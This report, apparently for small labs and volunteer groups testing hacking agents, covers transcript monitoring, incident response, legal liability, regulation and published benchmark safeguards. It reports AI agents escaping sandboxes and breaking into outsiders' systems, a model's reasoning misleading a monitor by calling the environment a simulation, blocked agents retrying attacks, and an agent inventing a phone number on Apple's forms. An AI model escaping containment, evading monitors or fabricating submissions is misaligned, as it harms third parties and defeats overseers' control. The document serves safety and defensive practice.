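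A group looking for dangerous behaviour can use the same method. It tells the reviewing model what the agent was allowed to do and asks whether any action went further. The model should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the relevant lines, because reviewing models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They can also miss material in the middle of a long transcript, so it helps to split it up. Dubois and colleagues found that a reviewing model sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading the transcript.

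A person then reads the transcripts that the model flagged and a sample of those it didn't, so that the group can estimate how much the model misses. Some runs are worth reading even if the model didn't flag them, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps and runs that solved a hard task but failed an easy one.

Having a model read the lab's 200 attempts would cost at most $1,500, since they use at most 500 million tokens and hosted Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens in July. The real cost should be much lower, because the harness resends the conversation every round and the total counts each repeat. A lab with its own model server needs only extra hours of computing. Costs rise quickly with the size of the incident, though, and the outside review of OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 of computing credits.

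### Misses and false alarms

The best evidence on what monitors miss comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing monitors on three of its own incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts afterwards, and a second stage filters the results. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

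The incident with Anthropic's research model is a reason not to hide the agent's reasoning from every reviewer. The monitor raised a flag only because the agent had noticed the harm and mentioned it in its reasoning. It flagged none of the actions or results. A small group should therefore review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and look into anything flagged in either pass. This doubles the cost of review, but that cost is small.

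Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is encouraging, but the company built the monitors after the incidents, with this kind of escape in mind, so the result is little evidence of how well they would detect new kinds of behaviour.

Reviewers can also miss an incident because they never receive the relevant transcripts, as happened in Anthropic's original search. Its wider search covered so many transcripts that it began with a crude filter for signs of internet access. A small group has fewer transcripts, so it can skip the filter and have a model read them all.

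False alarms are a serious problem in hacking tests because the permitted behaviour looks like an attack. The filters on Anthropic's public models flagged more than 40% of the agent's turns in each incident, including many before it reached the internet. They would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests because they would also stop legitimate ones.

Suppose two of the lab's 200 runs go wrong, and a more selective monitor catches 90% of bad runs but also flags 5% of good ones. It would flag about 12 runs, ten of them harmless. Four people can read 12 transcripts, but after ten false alarms they may not read the next one carefully. Paid staff make this mistake too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

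### What Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2

Once a group knows something has happened, it has to work out what it was. After July's break-in, Hugging Face had to use the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for this, because the filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Agents running on GLM-5.2 went through the log of more than 17,000 actions, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Using these agents also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

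This is good news for groups without a security team. A lab that tests open-weight models already has hardware that can run one, and the software is free. The lab should choose and try out the reviewing model before the first test, as Hugging Face advises, so that it doesn't discover during an incident that a hosted model refuses the job. Hosted models may also refuse routine reviews of hacking transcripts.

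Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so a lab can use it to test the model that reviews its agent's transcripts. If the model flags no problems, the lab needs a better model or better instructions for it.

But GLM-5.2 didn't replace Hugging Face's security staff. The company's monitoring had already flagged the problem, its engineers knew which logs to collect, and it hired outside forensic specialists. A volunteer group with the same model but no network records would have given the model much less evidence to analyze.

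The reviewing model should also differ from the model under test if possible. Dubois and colleagues note that models sometimes grade their own output, or that of similar models, too favourably. A group testing GLM-5.3 would do better to have a Kimi model check the transcripts, or to use both models and read the cases where they disagree.

### AISI's test of its own alarms

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives reason to doubt that standard cloud security alerts would warn a small group about a misbehaving agent. Many small groups rent cloud machines and may rely on these alerts. Over two weeks, AISI's staff used several models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the original. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

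The models found several real flaws. For less than £150 in tokens, a model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and used a small sensor on each machine, detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't name either product or give a detection rate, and this was a single exercise. Even so, a group that has only basic alerts can't rely on their absence to show that its agent behaved safely.

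The exercise also produced false alarms about flaws in the platform's source code. Asking a model to read the code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Sorting the reports took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive method. A volunteer group may not have an engineer who can do the sorting.

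Copying the whole exercise would be ambitious for a small group, although AISI spent less than £1,000 on tokens. A simpler drill takes an afternoon. One member works from inside the sandbox and does things the agent must not do, such as trying to contact an outside address or log in to the controller. The others see which alarms go off and how long each one takes.

### Who is awake when the alarm goes off

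An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. The break-in at Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. A volunteer collective can't easily guarantee that, because its members have jobs and sleep at night, and it's easy to leave an alert in a group chat for somebody else. Having members in distant time zones helps, provided each of them can stop the run and knows when they are on duty.

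The simplest answer for a small project is to run the agent only while someone is there. The four-person lab needs about 60 hours of computing for its 200 attempts, which is less than eight working days. Two people could split each day, and the lab could pause the virtual machines overnight. Being small helps here, because a company with thousands of agents can't do this.

Longer runs need a way to stop automatically. In a sealed lab, the listening computer can cut the power to the sandbox machine's network switch as soon as it detects traffic for an outside address. The run can also be set to pause unless a person confirms every half hour that they are still watching.

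Small groups can make these rules strict because a needless stop wastes a few dollars of computing and causes some annoyance. They can stop a run on weak evidence and investigate afterwards. The people on call at OpenAI on June 27 had to decide whether to end a suspicious run, and they let it continue. With an automatic rule, they would not have had to make that decision.

The rule should end or freeze the whole run instead of blocking one action, because a blocked agent may try again and the monitor may miss the next attempt. When Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with a monitor that blocked individual actions, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and had to be blocked again.

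When the lab stops a test, it must also preserve the evidence. It normally deletes each virtual machine after an attempt, which would destroy part of the record of an escape, so an alarm has to suspend the deletion and save a copy of the machine's state.

Automatic stopping works best when the rule is simple, as in a sealed lab. If an agent is allowed to use the internet, the rule has to separate acceptable from unacceptable messages to strangers and changes to public projects, and monitors for this still miss some unacceptable actions. A person with the authority to end those runs should watch them from start to finish. Stopping the agent quickly doesn't undo a message it has already sent, so someone still has to tell the recipient.

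## Who responds, and who is liable, when a test harms an outsider?

If an agent attacks a stranger's computer during a test, a university lab can get help with most of the response. A volunteer collective would have to do much of it alone, and some of its members could be personally liable for the damage. The legal protections for security researchers wouldn't help either group much, because they mostly cover people who probe a system on purpose.

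### The response, step by step

If a small group discovers on a Saturday evening that its agent has logged in to a company's server, AISI's actions in July are a good model for the first few hours. AISI ended its runs, isolated the machines and formally declared an incident. Later the same day, it cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

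A group with no security staff could work through seven steps:

1. Stop every run, including those that look normal, because other agents may have found the same way out. Disconnect the machines but leave them switched on, since turning them off erases whatever is in memory. If the model is hosted, cancel the group's access key.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone tidies up. Save a copy of each virtual machine, the transcripts and the network records, and write down who did what and when. Ask the cloud host the same day to keep its own records, which it may otherwise delete within weeks.
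3. Replace every password and key of the group's own that the agent could have seen. Only the owner or the issuing service can cancel a stolen one, so tell them at once. Nobody should log in to check whether a stolen password works, because that would be deliberate unauthorised access by a person.
4. Identify the people affected and tell them. The network records give the addresses the agent contacted, and public registers usually show which company runs each one. The message should give the times, what the agent took or changed, and a phone number that somebody will answer.
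5. Remove what the agent left behind, such as accounts, posts or software packages. Ask each platform to take the material down and keep a copy. The group must not go back into the victim's system to clean up without permission, however helpful that seems.
6. Report the incident to the police or the national response team, and to the group's university, funder and insurer if it has them.
7. Publish an account once the victims have closed the hole. It should explain which control failed, who noticed and how long it took, without including a working attack.

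Telling the victim is the most urgent task. European data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours after discovering a leak of personal data to notify the regulator, and the organisation needs the tester's records to assess the leak properly.

| Step | Help for a university lab | Help for a volunteer collective |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the runs | The university security office can disconnect machines | The machine's owner, or the cloud host if the group rents |
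| Preserve evidence | Security office, sometimes hired specialists | Nobody, apart from the cloud host's own records |
| Revoke credentials | University IT staff; outside services for stolen credentials | Outside services only |
| Tell those affected | Security office, lawyers, national response team | National response team, if it takes the case |
| Remove what the agent left | Platforms' abuse desks | Platforms' abuse desks |
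| Report | Lawyers, ethics board, insurer | Nobody; members must work out which country's authorities to contact |
| Publish | Supervisor and press office | Nobody |

Notifying victims would probably be the hardest part of responding for a collective. An email from a stranger admitting that an AI agent has broken into a company's database looks like a scam or an extortion attempt. A message from a university's security office is easier to verify. National response teams, which governments set up to handle computer attacks, can also pass on a warning, but they prioritise serious cases and may not pick up a volunteer's report outside office hours. There may also be many victims to contact. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

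A group that tells a victim about the harm also admits to causing it. If the victim hasn't noticed, a frightened volunteer could delete the logs and hope that nobody finds out. This would be wrong, and it could turn an accident into a crime, since destroying evidence to obstruct an investigation is itself an offence. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI ordering it to preserve all material relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A group should find a lawyer before its first test, because looking for one after an accident would delay warning the victim.

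### Whether an accident is a crime in the United States

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most of its offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. One clause covers a person who does this and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a prosecutor could use this clause against a company that tests a capable hacking model with its safeguards switched off and some internet access.

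Their argument has a weakness, because in that clause recklessness applies to the damage, but the access still has to be intentional. A tester who believed the sandbox was sealed didn't intend to access anything outside it. The three lawyers work for Ballard Spahr, a firm that advises clients on this kind of exposure, so they have some reason to emphasise the danger. They acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the break-in.

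The closest precedent they cite is the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program in 1988. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. The case shows that a student who loses control of a program can be guilty of a crime. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas a lab that seals its network is trying to keep its agent out of them. A tester who gives a hacking agent open internet access is closer to Morris's position, but still not very close.

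Federal prosecutors also have a policy on security research, the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, last updated in May 2022. Under it, they should decline to prosecute if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. The definition doesn't require the owner's consent, so it can protect someone who carefully examines a stranger's website.

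The definition doesn't fit an escaped agent well. An agent that breaks into a clinic's database to look for a flag isn't testing the clinic's security, and nobody in the group chose to access the database. The definition concerns the reason for accessing the particular computer, so it may not help the group to argue that the whole project was security research.

Another part of the policy would help more, because it bars prosecutors from charging someone with unauthorised access unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A student who was asleep while the agent attacked the clinic didn't know those facts. The protection would weaken if the student saw the attack and let the run continue. This gives a small group a legal reason to have the automatic stopping rule it needs anyway.

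These are instructions to prosecutors, and defendants can't enforce them in court. The policy also doesn't affect private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. Prosecutors' priorities can also change. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Federal prosecutors still seem unlikely to charge a careful lab that reported its own accident, but no lawyer could guarantee that they won't.

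Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. A small group can do the same in a page or two. A dated record showing that someone tested every outside connection before the run would be good evidence that the group wasn't reckless.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

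Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research. Its basic offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that this requirement may leave a gap when someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. The Act does cover reckless damage to a computer, but only if the person knows they are acting without authorisation.

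A British volunteer whose sandbox unexpectedly leaks has therefore probably committed no offence under the Act, but a volunteer who deliberately points an agent at a stranger's system without permission does commit one, even with good motives.

In May 2026 the UK government announced that a National Security Bill would amend the Computer Misuse Act. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this "a genuine turning point", but the plans that leaked soon afterwards were much narrower than campaigners had hoped. According to sources quoted in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the new legal defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security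 Council would qualify. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the country's cyber security workforce, hold that accreditation.

Few students or volunteers would qualify. Even an accredited researcher might not be protected when using an agent, because the plans require researchers to conduct tests personally and don't address whether an AI system's actions count as the researcher's own. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, and Parliament doesn't appear to have passed the bill by early December. Even a broader version would probably not cover an accidental attack, since campaigners have sought to protect deliberate security work.

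### Who pays for the damage

A victim can sue even if no one is convicted of a crime. The most likely claim is negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The victim would have to show that the tester failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Companies that suffered a break-in could sue, as could customers whose data leaked. Defendants might also sue one another. For example, a small group that borrowed a sandbox with an open connection might try to recover its losses from the sandbox's owner.

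A group that starts testing now can't argue, as OpenAI could in July, that nobody had seen an attack quite like this before, because newspapers worldwide have covered the summer's incidents. The group would do better to show that it knew about them and took reasonable precautions.

In California, a group sued over a test that harmed an outsider can't argue in its defence that the AI agent caused the harm autonomously. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code bars that defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, whether a hobbyist or a company like OpenAI. The group can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether its conduct caused the harm.

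The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows civil claims. The victim usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and investigating a break-in can easily cost more than that. But the claim depends on a violation of the Act, so the same problem of intent applies.

A volunteer collective may not be a legal person. In English law, a victim normally can't sue an unincorporated association in its own name and has to sue individual members instead. The most likely defendants are the person who ran the test and anyone who approved it. Many US states let a victim sue a non-profit association directly and don't hold people liable just for being members, but members are still liable for harm they cause through their own carelessness. If the group was trying to make money, a court might treat it as a partnership, in which each partner can be liable for the full damages.

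The federal Volunteer Protection Act shields unpaid volunteers at non-profits from some claims of ordinary negligence. It doesn't cover recklessness or gross negligence, and a victim's lawyer would probably argue that running a hacking agent that never refuses requests and has an open internet connection was reckless or grossly negligent.

Registering as a company or charity would protect members who had nothing to do with the accident, but not necessarily the one who left the connection open. University employees are better protected because the university is usually liable for mistakes they make in their work, but students and outside volunteers should check whether this includes them.

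None of this helps a victim if the tester has no money. A clinic that wins a judgment against three students may recover very little. Insurance would help both sides if the insurer has agreed in writing to cover an agent's attack on an outsider. A group that can't find such coverage at a price it can afford should probably stick to sealed tests.

A victim may decide not to sue even when the tester is rich. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. A small group shouldn't count on the same restraint, because a victim outside the AI industry has less reason to be patient.

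### Why California's and New York's AI laws leave small testers out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

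Both laws regulate companies that build the most powerful models. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough but convenient measure of how capable it may be, and the revenue threshold exempts universities and start-ups from paperwork designed for companies with compliance departments. A student society that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro hasn't trained it and has almost no revenue, so neither law requires the society to publish anything or report an escape.

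These thresholds make sense for regulating developers, but they don't measure how dangerous a test is. The same society could run a 2.8-trillion-parameter hacking agent with an open connection. Irregular, whose environment affected tests for three large developers, probably falls outside both laws too, since its business is testing models, not training them. A short legal duty to tell anyone whose system an agent has entered would suit small testers better than a scaled-down version of SB 53.

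### How regulators reacted to the 2026 incidents

Authorities have so far focused on big companies, mainly OpenAI. Alabama opened its own investigation after the attorneys general sent their August letter, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16.

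In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its testing, which it says broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits and impose fines of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

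The unfair-competition claim would be hard to use against a student society that doesn't sell or advertise anything. Public nuisance is broader, and the state's reasoning doesn't depend on OpenAI's size. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, says, "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves." This is just as true when the experimenter is a volunteer.

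A private lawsuit could matter more for small groups. On September 29 a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the same attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, explains that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access, but no damages. It is suing under California's anti-hacking law and argues that it can do so because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the attack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". If the court accepts the group's argument, a tester could be sued by an organisation that its agent never touched, even if the actual victim has forgiven the tester.

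In Europe the main dispute is about whether the law covers tests at all. The EU's AI Act requires the companies behind the strongest models to study and limit the dangers those models create. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

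Lawyers object that the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The lawyers' argument looks reasonable for OpenAI's unreleased research model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling when agents running on it joined the attack. It's also unclear whether an escape from a laboratory counts as "testing in real-world conditions", since nobody planned it.

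The duties in this dispute fall on companies that provide powerful models, and a small group such as a university lab doesn't normally become a provider by testing someone else's model. But if the Commission wins, developers may demand stricter security from outside testers who use their closed models.

Britain may eventually collect better information about such accidents. On October 19 the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed rules would follow consultation with industry, so it isn't yet known whether they will apply to small testers.

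### What a company's safe harbour can promise

Longpre and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safe harbour. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from being sued by a company if they follow its rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws, known as a vulnerability disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance should at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

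These promises matter a lot to someone testing ChatGPT, but much less to someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, who has no account for Moonshot to suspend and isn't using Moonshot's computers. A company can give up only its own claims, so even if Moonshot promised never to sue any researcher, a clinic that a researcher's agent attacked could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges.

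The cloud host is often the company whose agreement is most needed for a test of an open-weight model. It may see an outgoing attack and close the group's account, which would stop the agent but might also lock the group out of its evidence. Before running hacking tests, groups that rent machines should get the host's permission and ask how to reach its security staff at night.

Many companies already publish rules for people who find flaws in their systems. A company could add a promise not to sue a tester whose agent breaks in by accident, provided the tester took reasonable precautions, reports the break-in within a day and hands over the logs. This would give a frightened volunteer a reason to report the accident. However, it would cover only the companies that adopted it, and an agent might break into one that hadn't.

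### Where testers can report flaws and accidents

Whom a group should notify depends on the problem the test reveals. If the agent discovers an unknown flaw in software, the group should tell the developer privately and allow time for a repair. The group should promptly report a hole in the harness or the benchmark to its maintainers, because other groups may be relying on it.

Flaws in the model itself are harder to report. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers were unsure whether to notify a company before publishing and how much detail to reveal, and that some companies were far more likely to reply than others. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts, which kept the information from others who needed it. Even a quick reply helps less when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It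 can only improve the next version and warn companies that host the current one. The group should therefore also consider who needs to defend against the model, and a national response team may be a better first contact than the developer.

Accidents are reported through separate channels. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers, so volunteers can report incidents there, though they have no duty to. Public databases also record accidents. They are easy to search but depend heavily on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page lists the Hugging Face attack as incident 1604 and links it to 12 reports. A leak at a student society that no journalist had heard about would enter the database only if someone chose to submit it.

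The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies on AI to write and classify its entries. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* classes the Frontier Security case as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the article behind it reported no actual harm. The entry places the tests in the UK, although Frontier is an American start-up and the British connection was AISI's free software. It mentions a configuration flaw in the sandbox but doesn't identify the setting, so a lab that wanted to avoid Frontier's mistake wouldn't learn from it which setting to check.

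## What volunteer and academic groups have done so far

Volunteer and academic groups are good at designing tests for hacking agents, but they publish little about containing an agent that escapes. Governments and AI companies now use several university benchmarks, and work on one of them uncovered 34 previously unknown flaws in public software. Of the five projects compared below, only one describes limits on its agents' internet access, and none describes what it would do after an escape. The public knows of few accidents at small groups, but this is weak evidence of safety.

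### University benchmarks

Universities have mostly contributed benchmarks for other people to run. Cybench, an early one, has 40 tasks from capture-the-flag hacking contests, which is about the right size for the four-person lab described earlier. Real software is messier than contest tasks, so later benchmarks use flaws from real programs.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that developers had already repaired in 188 software projects. The agent gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The team, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eleven models, including the open-weight Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. The best result was GPT-5's 22% success rate on a sample of 300 tasks.

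Some of the agents' inputs also crashed versions of the software in which developers had already fixed the flaw. The researchers investigated these crashes and then ran agents on the current code of 431 projects. They confirmed 34 previously unreported flaws in total. Nine of these, found through the benchmark runs, had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. The team told the maintainers privately and promised to withhold the details until a fix was available or 90 days had passed. This is the clearest case of an academic group's hacking agents helping people outside the group, although the project used more than $40,000 of model access, which few volunteers could afford.

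ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running in July, is harder because the agent has to take control of a program instead of just crashing it. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built its 898 tasks from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, solved four.

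The paper appeared in May, and two of its observations look like warnings about what happened that summer. First, agents often ignored the assigned route. GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it didn't properly use the flaw it had been given. Second, the researchers cautioned that some tasks might be impossible, though they presented this as a limit on what the scores meant, not as a safety hazard.

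Academics designed ExploitGym, but some of its authors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the companies gave the team access to models with the filters off. Anthropic also helped with the Mythos Preview runs. At the average costs in the paper, one pass through all 898 tasks would cost about $31,000 with GPT-5.5 and $5,700 with GLM-5.1. A university lab might be able to afford the GLM-5.1 run, but a student society probably couldn't.

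Other organisations rely on these tests. Anthropic, Moonshot and Z.ai have all reported CyberGym scores for their models. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model at the time, they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single public benchmark, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. They did so because the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

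A small group can design a dangerous test, and someone with better containment can run it on the strongest models. People arguing about who should run such tests tend to overlook this division of labour. The designers still need trial runs, but a weaker model is probably enough to find most of the broken tasks.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) covers a different risk, that of agents behaving badly in ordinary office work. It tested seven models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 356 tasks such as handling confidential files. In some tasks the user wants something harmful, and in others a colleague tries to mislead the agent. Many runs failed before the agent had a chance to act unsafely. Of the remaining runs, a model used as a judge classified 49% of those with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% of those with OpenAI's o3-mini as unsafe.

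The researchers protected outsiders in a way that small groups could adopt. They ran their own copies of file-sharing, code-hosting and project-tracking websites and used language models to play the colleagues and customers, so an abusive message from the agent would have reached only another program. The simulation may be less convincing than a real office, but it shows that a lab can study how agents treat people without involving real people.

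The project also showed that a language model reviewing transcripts can miss damage. In about 15% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, the judge passed a run as safe even though a simple script had found damage, such as a leaked document. A group can write a similar script for its own sandbox to check after each run whether any protected file has changed.

### Non-profits and volunteers

Apart Research, a small non-profit, released a hacking benchmark called 3CB in 2024. Its 15 original challenges cover each stage of an attack in a standard industry catalogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75% of them, GPT-4o 73%, and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B 69%. Running every model on every challenge once cost about $500, and the group couldn't afford to repeat it often. It also wrote its own harness because Inspect wasn't yet public when it started, but a group starting today could use Inspect instead.

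Much of the testing that volunteers do carries hardly any of these risks. For example, EleutherAI's widely used evaluation harness mostly scores models' answers to written questions, so there is normally no agent to contain.

But newcomers can go beyond written questions. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a shared online document, describes projects that someone new to the field could finish in days or weeks, and readers are "free to just start with these projects" without asking permission. Many are harmless, such as looking for errors in an existing benchmark. Others, suggested by AISI, test whether an agent can earn money by trading shares, selling services on a freelance marketplace or running a small online business. The list estimates that each of these would take a week to a month.

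A share-trading test can use old prices, but a test on a real freelance marketplace involves real customers. The list links to existing benchmarks for the freelance and business projects, and a newcomer should probably start with those. This openness is how the field gets new people and ideas, but it also means that nobody necessarily checks a beginner's network settings before the agent starts.

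### An agent in the App Store

Some academics deliberately test agents outside a sandbox. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that sealed benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as forms, delays and other people's rules. They want researchers to run a few long tasks, mostly in real settings, and to read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on a score.

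In their first test, CRUX #1, researchers asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent, OpenClaw running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked in a virtual machine with broad permissions and had its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times, only once because the agent had made a mistake. The test cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking whether Apple had replied.

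The researchers took more care than most. They did two practice runs that stopped before submission, to avoid wasting Apple's time. They recorded every action, reasoning step and screenshot, and released the logs. A person checked the agent's progress every day, and Apple's rules required a person to approve the final release. They told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it.

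Even so, the agent gave Apple an invented phone number, and the researchers found out only when they reviewed the logs. The daily check was meant to catch a stalled agent, and it would have come too late anyway, since the agent went from an empty folder to a finished submission in less than an hour. The number was reserved for fiction, so no stranger got a call. But the agent had asked for help with a password earlier in the run, and this time it made something up instead of asking. The researchers suspect that their instructions encouraged this, because they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help.

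Kapoor and colleagues also mention AI Village, an experiment in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. This is trivial next to a break-in, but the intended recipients hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment either.

Kapoor's group now recommend a second agent that watches the first in real time and flags anything odd. A small project could follow a simpler rule and hold every email and form until a person has read it. One person could do this for the App Store test, where the agent submitted only a few forms. Reading hundreds of emails would be tedious, but anyone who saw that many in the queue would know that something had gone wrong.

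### Published safeguards

The table compares five of these projects.

| Project | Task | Models | Isolation | Records | Plan for an escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger 1,507 known flaws | Eleven, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 | Containers for the target programs; agents on the same machine as the test server | The agents' steps | None described |
| ExploitGym | Take control of programs in 898 tasks | Seven, including GLM-5.1 | Containers, plus virtual machines for kernel tasks; an allowlist for internet access | Transcripts and the files agents produced | None described |
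| OpenAgentSafety | 356 office tasks | Seven, including DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Containers; local copies of websites | Transcripts and the final state of files and websites | None described |
| 3CB | 15 hacking challenges | Several, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2 | Containers, reset between runs | All exchanges between model and sandbox | None described |
| CRUX #1 | Publish an iPhone app | Claude Opus 4.6 | A virtual machine with live internet access | Actions, reasoning and screenshots, all released | None described |

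Counting the safeguards gives an uneven picture:

| Safeguard | Projects that describe it |
|---|---|
| A container or virtual machine | 5 of 5 |
| A record of what the agent did | 5 of 5 |
| Telling developers or companies about discoveries | 3 of 5 |
| Limits on the agent's internet access | 1 of 5 |
| A person checking on the agent during the run | 1 of 5 |
| A plan for an agent that harms an outsider | 0 of 5 |

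These counts are minimums because they come from the projects' main descriptions of their set-ups. Research papers concentrate on results, and a careful group may have had a plan that it left unpublished or put in an appendix. The counts are a better guide to what a newcomer can copy than to how careful each group was. Newcomers do copy these descriptions, so it matters that most of them leave out the most important control.

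ExploitGym has the best published network rules. By default, its agents could reach only the test's internal network. A proxy, a program that all outside traffic had to pass through, let them contact a short list of sites for software packages and building tools. The researchers wanted to reduce security risks and stop agents from looking up answers. These rules are much stricter than the open connections that caused trouble at Irregular and AISI, but they still leave a live connection for fetching packages, the kind of route OpenAI's agents abused.

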